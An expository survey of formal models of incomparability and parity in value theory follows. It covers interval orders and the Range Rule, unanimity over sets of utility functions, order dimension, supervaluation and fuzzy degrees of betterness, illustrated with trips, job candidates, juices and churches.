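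For a longer series of trips, let Australia without a bonus have the interval [10, 15], and let each extra $100 raise both ends by 10. Australia with $100 is then [20, 25], and Australia with $1,000 is [110, 115]. If South Africa has the interval [10, 112], it is unranked with all eleven Australian trips from no bonus to $1,000, although each of these is better than the one before. Australia with $1,100 has the interval [120, 125], so it is better than South Africa. A long series of improvements to Australia can therefore leave it unranked with South Africa, but a large enough bonus still makes it better.

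In this example, a bonus of $50 or less does not make the Australian trip better than it was without the bonus, because the two intervals still overlap. With shorter Australian intervals a smaller bonus would be enough, and with intervals of zero length every extra dollar would make the trip better. But however wide we make the zone in which the Australian and South African trips are unranked, its boundaries are sharp. If the lower end of the Australian interval rises steadily with the bonus, $1,020 leaves the trips unranked and $1,021 makes Australia better.

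### A bonus on both sides

Now suppose that South Africa also comes with a $100 bonus, which makes it better than South Africa without one. Under the Range Rule, the interval for the improved trip must start above 112. Let it be [113, 215]. Every Australian trip with a bonus of up to $900 has an interval that ends at 105 or lower. South Africa with $100 is therefore better than Australia with $900, which is very hard to believe given that Australia with $1,000 was not better than South Africa with no bonus. Only the Australian trip with $1,000 remains unranked against the improved South African one.

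The same problem arises with other numbers. Suppose an improved version of an Australian trip is still unranked with the original South African trip. The improved version's interval must start no higher than the top of the South African interval, so the interval of the unimproved Australian trip must end below that top. But the interval for South Africa with a bonus must start above it. The improved South African trip is therefore better than every Australian trip that is unranked with the original South African trip except, possibly, the best. Even the best one is worse unless its interval reaches higher than that of the original South African trip.

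Four trips, each destination with and without $100, are enough for the two-way improvement pattern, in which neither bonus makes a trip better than the other destination. Rabinowicz proves that no intervals can represent this pattern:

1. Australia with the bonus is better than Australia without it. By the Range Rule, its interval starts above the top of the interval for Australia without the bonus.
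2. For the same reason, the interval for South Africa with the bonus starts above the top of the interval for South Africa without it.
3. Compare the tops of the two trips without bonuses. If Australia's is at least as high as South Africa's, Australia with the bonus starts above both and is better than South Africa.
4. If South Africa's is at least as high as Australia's, South Africa with the bonus starts above both and is better than Australia.

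Either way, one of the two bonuses makes its trip better than the other trip, which the case rules out. With the original intervals, [10, 40] for Australia and [5, 30] for South Africa, the Australian bonus does this. The interval for Australia with the bonus has to start above 40, so it lies entirely above the South African interval, which ends at 30.

The proof does not depend on the size of the bonus or the length of the intervals. Rabinowicz learned the objection in the 1970s from Sven Danielsson, who published it in 1983 in a Swedish paper about how one cannot measure well-being.

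The same reasoning is harmless when the intervals are periods of time. Suppose one meeting ends before a second starts, and a third ends before a fourth starts. Whichever of the first and third meetings ends sooner is over before either of the later ones begins. This is unsurprising, because all four have definite times on the same clock. With the trips, the comparison between Australia and South Africa is imprecise, but the comparison between each trip and the same trip plus $100 is clear. An interval order has to represent both kinds of comparison with the same intervals, so the imprecision between destinations interferes with the clear comparison.

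### Chang's two proofs

Chang gives two short proofs against the Range Rule, one of which also compares the tops of the intervals. It assumes that when two options are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equally good, either can be improved without becoming better than the other. One of the two intervals must reach at least as high as the other. Under the Range Rule, any improvement on the option with that interval must start above its top, and therefore above the top of the other interval as well. So any improvement would make that option better than the other, which contradicts the assumption.

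A defender of intervals could deny Chang's assumption. The original small-improvement argument needs an improvement on one side only, and interval orders can represent that. But the defender would have to deny the assumption for every pair of unranked options, so that in each pair any improvement to one of the options, however small, would make it better than the other. It is hard to think of a reason why this should be so, or to say whether that option would be Australia or South Africa.

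Chang's other proof concerns equality. Any item is as good as itself, and its interval is the same on both sides of that comparison, so items with the same interval must be equally good. The Range Rule implies that they are not equally good, because identical intervals overlap. Rabinowicz answers that Chang misunderstands the model. A range of strengths is permissible, but no one may have two of them at once. At any moment, a traveller wants the trip to Australia with one particular strength, so she must be indifferent between that trip and itself.

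The answer works for a single item, but when Gert suggested in correspondence that an item may not be as good as itself, Chang replied that the proof could use an item and its twin instead. Two tickets for exactly the same tour, for example, each have the interval [10, 40], and the model allows a traveller to want one with strength 40 and the other with strength 10. The Range Rule therefore leaves the tickets unranked when they ought to be equally good.

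Rabinowicz's answer does not help here, and his own criticism of the model supports Chang. He points out that two distinct items are equally good under the Range Rule only if they share an interval of zero length, which will hardly ever happen. Gert accepted that equality would be rare. It may be rare between two very different careers, but not between duplicates.

Making a special exception that counts all identical intervals as equal would not help. A trip to Australia and a trip to South Africa might both have the interval [10, 40] without being equally good, because reasonable travellers could prefer either. The two tickets have the same pair of intervals as the two trips but stand in a different relation, so no rule based only on the intervals can get both cases right.

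### Which strengths can go together

According to Rabinowicz, the model is wrong to require that even the weakest permissible preference for the better trip be stronger than the strongest one for the worse trip. If the Australia trip has the interval [10, 30], the same trip with $100 added would presumably have something like [11, 31]. These intervals overlap almost completely, yet the trip with the bonus is plainly better. An example with three reasonable travellers shows how this is possible.

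| Traveller | Australia | Australia with $100 | South Africa | South Africa with $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keen on Australia | 30 | 31 | 10 | 11 |
| Indifferent | 20 | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Keen on South Africa | 10 | 11 | 30 | 31 |

All three travellers want each trip more with the bonus than without it, and they agree on nothing else, which is the two-way improvement pattern. But an interval records only the lowest and highest numbers in a column. The intervals would stay the same if we added a fourth traveller who wanted Australia with strength 30 and Australia plus $100 with strength 11. Each strength is permissible on its own, but together they mean she would rather go without the money, which is unreasonable.

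Gert's model implicitly allows any combination of strengths from the separate intervals, so it can exclude the fourth traveller only if the two intervals don't overlap at all. This is why a $100 bonus has such a large effect. Rabinowicz later called the approach too "atomistic", because it limits the strength of preference for each item but not the combinations of strengths. A weaker rule, on which an option is better if both ends of its interval are higher, would allow the intervals to overlap, but it would not explain why nobody may prefer the worse trip.

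Gert had supported his intervals by comparing them with imprecise probabilities, and Rabinowicz shows that the same difficulty arises there. Suppose someone thinks the probability of rain on a certain day next spring is between 0.3 and 0.6. The probability that it rains and an unrelated die roll does not give a six is five sixths of this, so it lies between 0.25 and 0.5. These ranges overlap, but rain is certainly more probable than the two together, because the probability of both is lower whatever probability she settles on for rain. The ranges alone do not show that one probability is always five sixths of the other.

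Separate intervals also cannot adequately represent complete incomparability, which Rabinowicz defines as a case where it is impermissible to prefer either item or to be indifferent. A possible example is a parent who must choose which of two children to save. If each option has at least one permissible strength of preference, there is also a permissible way to compare them. Giving one option an empty interval would prevent this, but would also make that option incomparable with everything else. Rabinowicz is not sure that such cases exist, at least as a matter of rationality rather than morality, but a general model should not rule them out.

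### Gert's second attempt

In 2015 Gert accepted that Chang and Rabinowicz had found serious formal problems, and he offered an improved interval model, though the model was not his main point. He derived it from a response-dependent account of practical rationality, on which the rationality of a choice depends in some way on how people respond to it. His 2004 article had already moved in this direction by tying our valuations to whether we understand certain choices or find them puzzling. Gert argued that the derivation helps explain why we have a concept of value that suits Rabinowicz's model, which starts with whole preference orderings rather than a separate range for each item. He concluded that his view, Chang's and Rabinowicz's support one another.

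This defence of intervals concedes a great deal. Fishburn's theorem means that no choice of numbers lets the Range Rule allow the judgements about the two trips with bonuses. Those judgements cannot all hold as long as each option has its own interval and "better" means "wholly above". An improved model has to change the rule or restrict which strengths can go together.

A new rule might deal with the trips, but if it used only the intervals, it would have to treat the two identical tickets the same way as two different trips with matching intervals. Restricting which combinations are permissible can handle both cases. But once we know which combinations are permissible, as in the table of travellers, we can work out which trips are better without using the intervals. Gert's account of rationality may still explain why more than one preference is reasonable. An interval also remains a natural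 way to describe how strongly someone may want a single option, but it is much less useful for comparing that option with others.

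## Job candidates and blended juices: agreement among several utility functions

Gert's intervals recorded how strongly a traveller may want each trip, but not which strengths can go together. A set of utility functions keeps that information, because each function scores all the options at once. Under the unanimity rule, one option is better than another exactly when every function in the set gives it the higher score. (Economists also apply the rule to gambles, by comparing expected scores under each function.)

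Piggins and Salles (2007), in *Instances of Indeterminacy*, describe a university department choosing between two candidates and caring only about research and teaching. If one candidate is much better at research and only slightly worse at teaching, most members would probably rank her first. If she is instead much worse at teaching, they may be unable to rank the two.

### Research counts for 40 to 60 per cent

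Suppose candidate A scores 8 for research and 4 for teaching, while candidate B scores 4 for research and 8 for teaching. A+ is like A but scores 8.5 for research, and B+ is like B but scores 8.5 for teaching. The members agree that research should count for between 40 and 60 per cent of the total, but they have no good reason to pick one figure in that range. If w is the weight on research, a candidate's total is w × research + (1 − w) × teaching.

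| Candidate | Research, teaching | Total at w = 0.4 | Total at w = 0.5 | Total at w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8, 4 | 5.6 | 6 | 6.4 |
| A+ | 8.5, 4 | 5.8 | 6.25 | 6.7 |
| B | 4, 8 | 6.4 | 6 | 5.6 |
| B+ | 4, 8.5 | 6.7 | 6.25 | 5.8 |

A+ is better than A, and B+ is better than B, because each pair differs only in research and research always counts for something. But B has a higher total than A+ at a weight of 0.4 and a lower one at 0.6, so neither is better. The same is true of A and B+. This is the two-way improvement pattern, which neither a semiorder nor an interval order can represent.

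Without B+, the table shows the single improvement pattern. To show the repeated pattern, we can add A++, who scores 9 for research and 4 for teaching. Her total is 6 at the lowest research weight and 7 at the highest, so she is better than A+ but still unranked with B.

Suppose A scores r for research and 4 for teaching. Her total is higher than B's when wr + 4(1 − w) > 4w + 8(1 − w), which simplifies to wr > 4. The research score she needs is highest at w = 0.4, where it must be above 10, and lowest at w = 0.6, where it must be above 6.67. So she is better than B if her research score is above 10, worse if it is below 6.67, and otherwise unranked relative to B. If she improves by half a point at a time from 7 to 10, all seven versions of her are unranked relative to B.

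With a score of exactly 10, the candidate ties with B at a weight of 0.4 and beats B at every other weight. Rabinowicz would say that she is at least as good as B but neither better nor equally good. Chang's definition would put the two on a par, which Rabinowicz finds implausible for such a lopsided comparison.

The rule gives a strict partial order, and it satisfies PI-transitivity if "equally good" means tied under every function. Two candidates with identical scores tie at every weight, so either can replace the other in any comparison. A and B tie only at a weight of 0.5. Assigning each candidate a separate interval would not distinguish A and B from candidates with identical scores, because the totals for A and B both range from 5.6 to 6.4.

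The unanimity rule becomes the Range Rule if the set includes every combination of numbers from the separate intervals, even those that no single weight could produce.

### What belongs in the set

Amartya Sen has used this approach since the early 1970s. Different measures of inequality can rank the same income distributions differently, and Sen counts one distribution as more unequal than another only if all the relevant measures rank it that way. He later proposed a range of weights for comparing lives in terms of health, literacy and other "functionings", much like the range in the candidates example.

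Rabinowicz uses the same mathematics but interprets the rankings differently. In his model, each ranking is a preference ordering that someone may reasonably have, and x is better than y if every permissible ordering ranks x above y. In a later paper, he connects these orderings with weights. Several ways of weighing research against teaching may be equally justified, and they support different preferences between A and B.

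Unlike Sen's, his orderings can also leave some pairs unranked. If some permissible orderings rank A above B and others rank B above A, the two are on a par. If every permissible ordering leaves them unranked, they are incomparable. The betterness relation may be the same in both cases, so it is not enough to distinguish parity from incomparability.

The set should contain overall rankings, not a separate ranking for each quality. If its two members were research alone and teaching alone, a candidate who scored 100 for research and 7.9 for teaching would not be better than B, who scores 4 and 8. With weights from 0.4 to 0.6, she is much better than B, as she should be. Rabinowicz similarly argues that, for cars that differ in speed and comfort, requiring agreement between the separate aspects would rule out any trade-off between them.

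The set may also omit intermediate weights. With only the weights 0.4 and 0.6, every comparison in the table would be the same, but no function would treat A and B as tied. Rabinowicz considers requiring that if people may prefer either of two options, they may also be indifferent between them. David Braddon-Mitchell gave him the counterexample that one may reasonably prefer analytic to continental philosophy, or the reverse, but indifference between them seems irrational. So the betterness relation alone does not determine which functions are in the set.

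### Better at both endpoints

The difference between two candidates' totals changes linearly with the weight on research, so a candidate who is ahead at both 0.4 and 0.6 is ahead at every weight in between. Two orderings are therefore enough to reproduce the example. At 0.4 the order, from best to worst, is B+, B, A+, A, and at 0.6 it is A+, A, B+, B.

The weakened version of the Range Rule, which requires only that both ends of the better option's interval be higher, works the same way. The lower ends give one ordering, the upper ends give another, and the rule requires the two to agree.

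Any two orderings can be turned into such intervals. For the candidates, we can use the total at 0.4 as the lower end and 10 plus the total at 0.6 as the upper end. A has the interval [5.6, 16.4], A+ has [5.8, 16.7], B has [6.4, 15.6] and B+ has [6.7, 15.8]. The weakened rule gives all the right results, including the two-way improvement pattern.

The weakened rule can represent the pattern, but only with intervals that do not show how good a candidate might reasonably be. The extra 10 is there only to keep the upper end above the lower one. If we used the actual ranges of the totals, A+ would have [5.8, 6.7] and B would have [5.6, 6.4], and the rule would wrongly make A+ better than B.

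Chang discusses a close variant called the Pareto Interval Rule, which also counts x as better than y if one end of x's interval is higher than the same end of y's and the other ends are equal. Under this rule, two options are on a par only if one interval extends beyond the other at both ends. Chang argues that no other interval rule allows parity, given some plausible assumptions, including those behind the two proofs against the Range Rule.

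### Apple, orange and pineapple

Chang then gives a case that even this rule cannot represent. Apple, orange and pineapple juice are on a par in tastiness. A blend of any two is tastier than either ingredient, but not tastier than the third juice, which has a rather different taste.

To see why intervals fail, suppose apple juice has the interval [1, 6], orange [2, 5] and pineapple [3, 4]. A blend of apple and pineapple that is better than both ingredients must start at 3 or higher and end at 6 or higher, which makes it better than orange juice too. The intervals of any three options on a par must fit one inside another, so anything better than the options with the widest and narrowest intervals is also better than the one in the middle, a result Chang calls "pair dictatorship".

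Three orderings can reproduce the case. Imagine three people, each with a different favourite juice, who rank the drinks as follows.

| Rank | Prefers apple | Prefers orange | Prefers pineapple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Apple and orange | Orange and pineapple | Apple and pineapple |
| 2 | Apple and pineapple | Apple and orange | Orange and pineapple |
| 3 | Apple | Orange | Pineapple |
| 4 | Orange and pineapple | Apple and pineapple | Apple and orange |
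| 5 | Orange | Pineapple | Apple |
| 6 | Pineapple | Apple | Orange |

All three rank every blend above both of its ingredients, and they do not agree about any other pair.

Two orderings cannot do this. Each juice has to rank at least as high as the blend without it in at least one ordering, since otherwise that blend would be better than the juice. With three juices and only two orderings, one ordering must rank two of the juices this way, say apple and orange. In that ordering, apple is at least as high as the orange-pineapple blend, which is above orange. Orange is at least as high as the apple-pineapple blend, which is above apple, so apple would rank above itself, which is impossible.

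One may doubt whether blended juice is always better than its ingredients. Rabinowicz gives a more secure example with the same structure, which Erik Carlson had pointed out to him in a book by Fishburn. Its six options differ in three qualities. In the department's case, the third quality could be administration. If we write each candidate's scores in the order research, teaching, administration:

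- (6, 6, 6) is better than (5, 6, 6) and (6, 5, 6).
- (5, 6, 7) is better than (5, 6, 6) and (5, 5, 7).
- (6, 5, 7) is better than (6, 5, 6) and (5, 5, 7).

Each of these judgements is hard to deny because it compares two candidates who differ in only one score. All the other pairs involve a trade-off. Suppose the department accepts three sets of weights, each giving 60 per cent to one quality and 20 per cent to each of the others. Then no other pair is ranked, and the candidates have the same structure as the drinks. Weighted totals of research and teaching alone could never produce this structure, because it requires more than two orderings, and two are always enough to represent the rankings on which such totals agree.

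### How many orderings are needed

The dimension of a partial order is the smallest number of complete orderings whose agreement reproduces it. The two-way pattern has dimension 2 and the juice case has dimension 3. Mathematicians usually require these orderings to have no ties. Allowing ties changes the dimension only when the partial order is itself a complete ranking with ties, which then needs one ordering instead of two.

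In 1941 Ben Dushnik and E. W. Miller proved that every strict partial order is the agreement of some set of complete orderings. For a finite list of options, the proof is short. *Ordered Sets for Data Analysis* (2019) describes the main step, which is to build a complete ordering from the bottom up by repeatedly placing an option that is not better than any of those remaining. This ordering preserves every fact about what is better than what.

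If x and y are unranked, this procedure can place them in either order. To put x below y, we first place everything that x is better than, which does not include y, and then place x. We can put y below x in the same way. Together, the orderings that the procedure allows agree on every pair where one option is better and disagree on every unranked pair.

This makes the unanimity rule so flexible that, if we can choose any functions we like, it fits every strict partial order. Its success with the three improvement patterns is therefore not much evidence for it. Semiorders and interval orders exclude certain patterns of judgement, so a case can count against them. The unanimity rule excludes more patterns when something limits the set of functions, such as a range of weights on two qualities, and the juice pattern would then count against it.

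The structures compare as follows.

| Case | Semiorder? | Interval order? | Dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single improvement | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| Repeated improvement | No | Yes | 2 |
| Two-way improvement | No | No | 2 |
| Juices and blends | No | No | 3 |

An order can have a low dimension even if intervals cannot represent it, as the two-way pattern shows, and some orders that intervals represent easily have a high dimension. Issie Rabinovitch proved, however, that semiorders have a dimension of at most 3, and *Hereditary Semiorders and Enumeration of Semiorders by Dimension* (2018) builds on this result to count the semiorders with dimension 2.

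*Dimension Bounds of Classes of Interval Orders* (Biró and Wan, 2021) shows why three orderings are enough. Its construction first sorts the options into layers. The first layer contains the options that are not better than any other, and each later layer contains the remaining options that are better only than options in earlier layers. In a semiorder all the intervals have the same length, so an option can be unranked only with options in its own layer or the layers next to it. One ordering uses the lower ends of the intervals in odd layers and the upper ends in even layers, and a second does the opposite. These two orderings disagree about every unranked pair in neighbouring layers. A third ordering keeps the layers in order but reverses the first ordering within each one.

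Interval orders have no maximum dimension. The proof uses all the intervals between whole numbers from 1 to n. Two intervals such as [1, 3] and [3, 7] share an endpoint, so they are unranked, and at least one ordering must place [1, 3] above [3, 7]. For any fixed number of orderings, if n is large enough, Ramsey's theorem (which says that large enough collections must contain certain regular patterns) implies that a single ordering does this twice in a row, placing some [i, j] above [j, k] and [j, k] above [k, m]. That ordering therefore places [i, j] above [k, m], although [k, m] lies wholly above [i, j] and should rank higher.

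A high dimension requires intervals of many different lengths. Biró and Wan prove that the dimension is at most 5 when the intervals have only two lengths, and they leave open whether any such order has a dimension above 3. The upper limit grows only logarithmically with the number of lengths.

Any complete ordering of a finite list can be written as a utility function, but some complete orderings of infinite sets cannot. Suppose a department ranks candidates by research and uses teaching only to break ties, and both scores can be any real number. This is a single complete ordering, so its dimension is 1. But *Order-theoretic models for decision-making* (2024) points out that reproducing it by agreement among utility functions requires uncountably many of them. A set of orderings is therefore a more general model than a set of utility functions, although the difference does not matter for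 a shortlist.

### False, or neither true nor false

B has the higher total at a weight of 0.4, and A has the higher total at 0.6. On one reading, it is false that A is better than B, because A does not have the higher total at every weight. It is also false that B is better, and false that they are equally good. Rabinowicz understands his permissible orderings this way, which makes A and B definitely unranked.

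The other reading uses supervaluation, a theory about vague language. A vague word can be made precise in several admissible ways, called sharpenings, and a sentence is true only if it is true on all of them. Suppose "old" could mean at least 60 or at least 65. If Jim is 64, "Jim is old" is neither true nor false. "Jim is old or Jim is not old" is still true, because it is true on both sharpenings.

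If each weight is a sharpening of "better", "A is better than B" is neither true nor false. But every weight gives a complete ranking, so it is true that either one candidate is better or the two are equally good. Broome's *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness* calls this soft incommensurateness, as opposed to the hard kind on the first reading.

The two readings differ on whether the judgements in the small-improvement argument are true. On the first, all three are true: neither A nor B is better, A+ is better than A, and A+ is not better than B. On the second, it is definitely false that all three hold, because at least one is false at every weight. A and B tie only at a weight of 0.5, where A+ scores 6.25 and B scores 6. The argument is still tempting because none of "A is better than B", "B is better than A" and "A+ is better than B" is true.

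Piggins and Salles remark that Sen comes very close to supervaluation. He says that one distribution is more unequal than another if all the measures agree that it is. He would only need to add that "it is *not* more unequal" is true only if all the measures agree on that too. Sugden, in *On Modelling Vagueness—and on not Modelling Incommensurability*, accepts several eligible rankings as a model of vagueness, but reserves "incommensurability" for things that lack a common property to compare. He thinks that treating vagueness and incommensurability in the same framework causes confusion.

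Rabinowicz objects to a mixed view he finds in Chang's earlier work, where each utility function is a legitimate evaluation but disagreement among them makes it false that either option is better. If A and B are definitely on a par, an evaluation that ranks A higher is incorrect, so it is hard to see how it could be legitimate. Preferring A avoids this problem, because someone can prefer A without claiming that A is better. But someone who prefers A because the reasons for A seem stronger may find it awkward to deny that A is better. Rabinowicz suggests that they can consistently deny this if they recognise that their weighting of the reasons is optional.

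Both readings give the same list of pairs in which one candidate is definitely better, but they differ on the remaining pairs. Chang's committee, which concluded after long study that neither philosopher was more talented, fits the first reading better. The second suits a department that has not settled how much research should count, since its members have no grounds for insisting that neither candidate is better.

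### Why stop at 0.4?

With a lower limit of 0.4, A is unranked with B if her research score is 10 and better if it is 10.01. If the limit were 0.39, she would need a score above 10.26 to be better. It is hard to believe that either limit is exactly right, and the set's sharp boundary produces a sharp boundary in betterness. Semiorders and interval orders have the same problem.

Under supervaluation, "A is better than B" goes from neither true nor false to true as A's research score rises past 10, instead of from false to true. Broome regards this as a softer transition, but Piggins and Salles point out that it is still a transition, and in this example it happens at the same score.

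Rabinowicz (2009), in *Incommensurability and Vagueness*, proposes making the edge of the set of permissible orderings vague. His example compares the current world with two alternatives that each add one person, who is better off in the second. Suppose that adding the person at the lower level of well-being clearly makes the world neither better nor worse, but that the higher level is a borderline case. On one sharpening of the set, every permissible ordering ranks the world with the happier person above the original, so it is better. Another sharpening adds orderings that rank the original equal or higher, so the two worlds are on a par. It is therefore indeterminate whether adding the happier person makes the world better. Adding the less happy person leaves the world on a par with the original on both sharpenings, so some pairs are definitely unranked even though the set has a vague edge.

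For the candidates, suppose the lowest reasonable weight on research could be anything from 0.38 to 0.42. The score that A has to exceed to be better than B then lies between 9.52 and 10.53. If A scores 9, she is definitely unranked with B. If she scores 11, she is definitely better, and if she scores 10, it is indeterminate whether she is better.

Broome once argued against combining a vague edge with definitely unranked pairs. He relied on his collapsing principle: if x is definitely not better than y, but it is not definite that y is not better than x, then y is definitely better than x. B is definitely not better than the candidate who scores 10, and it is indeterminate whether that candidate is better than B. The principle implies that she is definitely better, so the case could not be borderline. Broome now accepts that the principle has exceptions, though he still finds it attractive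 in ordinary cases. Rabinowicz's proposal is therefore coherent, but someone who accepts the principle for betterness will reject it.

A critic can also ask why the vague region should run from exactly 0.38 to exactly 0.42. Making those limits vague would raise the same question about the new ones. This problem seems unavoidable in a model that uses precise numbers, but it matters less for conclusions that do not depend on the exact limits. The two-way pattern is one such conclusion, since it arises with any range that extends below 0.47 and above 0.53. Whether a candidate with a research score of 10 is better than B does depend on the limits, so a department should not put much trust in the model's result there. The yes-or-no result also hides the fact that the share of weights at which A beats B rises gradually from none to all as her research score goes from 6.67 to 10.

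## Stonehenge and the churches: betterness as a matter of degree

A job candidate whose research gets slightly better each year gradually goes from being worse than her rival to being better. In *Is incommensurability vagueness?*, Broome (1997) describes a general way to study such changes. He lines up churches from the most impressive, St Peter's, to the least, the gospel chapel in Stoke Pewsey, and compares each with Stonehenge, which is not in the line. Broome thinks St Peter's is more impressive than Stonehenge, and Stonehenge more impressive than the chapel. For some churches in between, including Salisbury Cathedral, it is indeterminate whether they are more impressive than Stonehenge.

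Real churches differ by noticeable steps, so Broome imagines a continuous chain of them. He calls a chain ordered by some quality, together with a fixed "standard" outside it, a standard configuration. The standard ranks below the top of the chain and above the bottom. The careers example also fits, with an adventurous job as the standard and a secure job at varying salaries as the chain.

If more than one church lies in this indeterminate zone, none of them can be exactly as impressive as Stonehenge. If one were, then by PI-transitivity every church above it would be more impressive than Stonehenge.

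The sentence "this church is more impressive than Stonehenge" seems to become steadily truer as one moves up the zone. Fuzzy preference relations represent these degrees of truth with numbers.

### Degrees, transitivity and cuts

A fuzzy preference relation gives each ordered pair of options a number R(x, y) from 0 to 1, the degree to which x is better than y. *Decomposition of fuzzy relations* (2023) counts any function of this kind as a fuzzy relation, and writers add to this definition in different ways. In *Compatible extensions and consistent closures* (2017), R(x, y) is the degree to which x is at least as good as y, and there is more than one way to derive strict betterness from it. Suppose x is at least as good as y to degree 0.8, and y is at least as good as x to degree 0.5. The degree to which x is better than y could be the difference, 0.3, or the degree to which y is not at least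 as good as x, 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

Another convention requires R(x, y) and R(y, x) to add up to 1. *Least Absolute Deviation Utility for Trapezoidal Fuzzy Preference Relations* (2025) credits it to Orlovsky and Tanino. It is convenient, but it gives 0.5 each way both to two identical candidates and to two very different candidates when opinion is evenly divided between them. Without it, the identical pair can have 0 each way.

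Transitivity now has to be a rule about degrees of betterness. If x is better than y to degree 0.8, and y is better than z to degree 0.7, the two main conditions set different lower limits on the degree to which x is better than z.

- Minimum transitivity: R(x, z) must be at least the smaller of R(x, y) and R(y, z), here 0.7.
- Łukasiewicz transitivity, after the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz: R(x, z) must be at least R(x, y) + R(y, z) − 1, here 0.5. If the sum is below 1, the limit is 0.

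A third condition, the product condition, multiplies the two degrees, which gives 0.56. A relation can also nearly meet a condition, and *Measuring and aggregating ε-T-transitive fuzzy relations* (2026) measures how close it comes. One relation in that paper meets the product condition to degree 0.53.

The two main conditions differ most over long chains. If every option is better than the next to degree 0.99, minimum transitivity guarantees that the first is better than the last to at least degree 0.99, however long the chain. Under the Łukasiewicz condition, the guaranteed degree falls to 0.5 after fifty steps and to 0 after a hundred.

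A cut turns degrees back into a yes-or-no relation. Under the cut at 0.75, for example, x is better than y when R(x, y) is above 0.75, while the cut at 1 requires a degree of exactly 1. Under minimum transitivity every cut is transitive, because R(x, z) is at least as high as the smaller of R(x, y) and R(y, z), so it passes the cut whenever they both do. The Łukasiewicz condition guarantees transitivity only for the cut at 1.

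### Degrees from weights

The numbers could come from the range of weights that each criterion may be given. Of the department's two candidates, A scores 8 for research and 4 for teaching, while B scores 4 for research and 8 for teaching. Research may count for anything from 40 to 60 per cent. Let R(x, y) be the share of this range in which x has the higher weighted total. A beats B when research counts for more than 50 per cent, so R(A, B) is 0.5. A+ scores 8.5 for research and 4 for teaching, and beats B when research counts for more than about 47.1 per cent, so R(A+, B) is about 0.65.

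For research scores between 6.67 and 10, with teaching fixed at 4, the degree is 3 − 20/r, where r is the research score.

| Research score | 7 | 8 | 8.5 | 9 | 9.5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree to which she is better than B | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 1 |

A+ beats A at every weight, so R(A+, A) is 1. It would still be 1 if A+ were better by only a hundredth of a point.

Degrees of this kind always satisfy the Łukasiewicz condition. If x beats y at 80 per cent of the weights and y beats z at 70 per cent, the first comparison fails at 20 per cent and the second at 30 per cent. Both therefore hold for at least half the weights, and x beats z at all of those.

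The exact degrees depend on how the range of weights is described. Instead of saying that research counts for 40 to 60 per cent, the department could describe the same range as a ratio of research to teaching between 2:3 and 3:2. If the shares are spread evenly over the ratio, A is better than B to degree 0.6 instead of 0.5, even though nothing about the candidates has changed. Only degrees of 0 and 1 are independent of such choices, as long as every part of the range gets some share.

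### Degrees from a difference in scores

Degrees of betterness can also come from giving each option a single score and applying the logistic function R(x, y) = 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is x's score minus y's. Equal scores give 0.5, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. This restores the gradual limit of discrimination that Luce left out by using a fixed threshold.

The degree is above 0.75 exactly when e^−d is below 1/3, so d must be above ln 3 (about 1.10). The cut at 0.75 is therefore a semiorder with a threshold of ln 3. A cut at 0.9 has a threshold of ln 9 (about 2.20), and a cut at 0.5 has no threshold, so it is a complete ranking.

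We can reuse the scores from the career example: 0 for the legal career, 0.6 for the philosophical one and 1.2 for the better-paid legal one. The better-paid legal career is better than the original legal career to degree 0.77, but better than the philosophical career only to degree 0.65. The cut at 0.75 therefore reproduces the single improvement pattern, but not the repeated or two-way patterns, which no semiorder can reproduce.

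The logistic function and the shares of weights disagree sharply about easy cases. If a $1,000 raise adds only 0.05 to the score, the logistic function makes the better-paid of two nearly identical jobs better to degree 0.51, hardly more than an even split, while the shares of weights make it better to degree 1. Using degrees therefore does not by itself determine whether a model fits small improvements.

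### Three candidates in a circle

Now suppose the department judges research, teaching and administration, and accepts three sets of weights, each giving 60 per cent to one quality and 20 per cent to each of the other two. The three sets count equally. Three new candidates have the following scores, in the order research, teaching, administration.

| Candidate | Scores | Total, research at 60% | Total, teaching at 60% | Total, administration at 60% |
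|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 8, 6, 4 | 6.8 | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| D | 6, 4, 8 | 6.0 | 5.2 | 6.8 |
| E | 4, 8, 6 | 5.2 | 6.8 | 6.0 |

C beats D on two of the three sets of weights, D beats E on two, and E beats C on two. Each is therefore better than the next to degree 2/3, and the cut at one half makes C better than D, D better than E, and E better than C. This is Condorcet's voting paradox, with sets of weights in place of voters. C is better than E only to degree 1/3, which violates minimum transitivity because that requires at least 2/3, but satisfies the Łukasiewicz condition, which requires only 1/3.

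The cut at 1 is the unanimity rule, and it leaves all three candidates unranked. (With a continuous range of weights the two can differ slightly. A candidate with 10 for research ties with B at the single weight of 40 per cent, which takes up no share of the range, so her degree is 1 although the verdict is not unanimous.)

Raising the cut prevents cycles only in shortlists up to a certain length. Ten options cannot form a cycle in which every step has a degree above 0.9. Each step would fail on less than a tenth of the weights, so all ten would hold together on some weights, which is impossible because each weighting ranks the options without cycles. With eleven options in rotated orders, however, every step can have a degree of 10/11, or about 0.91. A cut at 0.9 is therefore safe for a shortlist of ten but not of eleven, and no cut below 1 is safe for every length.

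### Almost better

Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021), in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, make constructive use of such cycles. They measure how close A is to being better than B by the share of preference orderings, among those someone may reasonably have, in which A ranks higher. If the share is just below 1, A is "almost better". They find Einstein and Bach hard to compare as geniuses, but find it a little easier to favour Einstein over Chopin, easier again over Schumann, and no trouble at all over Salieri.

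Hájek and Rabinowicz mainly apply their account to an argument of Derek Parfit's. The argument starts with a population whose lives are excellent, and each later population is much larger but has slightly worse lives. Every step looks like an improvement, yet the series ends with an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living. Hájek and Rabinowicz suggest that some of the steps are only almost improvements.

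They illustrate this with four populations, each larger than the one before, who spend their lives listening to Bach, Strauss, Kenny G and the local army band. Three reasonable orderings agree that larger numbers can make up for a slight loss of quality, except where music turns into muzak. They disagree about where that happens. Two of the three orderings favour each population over the one before it, but all three rank the Bach listeners above the army band's audience. The last population is therefore worse than the first, even though each step along the way was almost an improvement. (Two thirds is a low standard for "almost", but longer series allow any standard short of unanimity.)

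These degrees of betterness are not degrees of truth. On this view, if 99 of 100 permissible orderings favour A, it is still false that A is better than B. Hájek and Rabinowicz accept that someone could instead treat the orderings as sharpenings of a vague word and say that it is "almost determinate" that A is better. They prefer their own reading because they define betterness in terms of fitting preferences.

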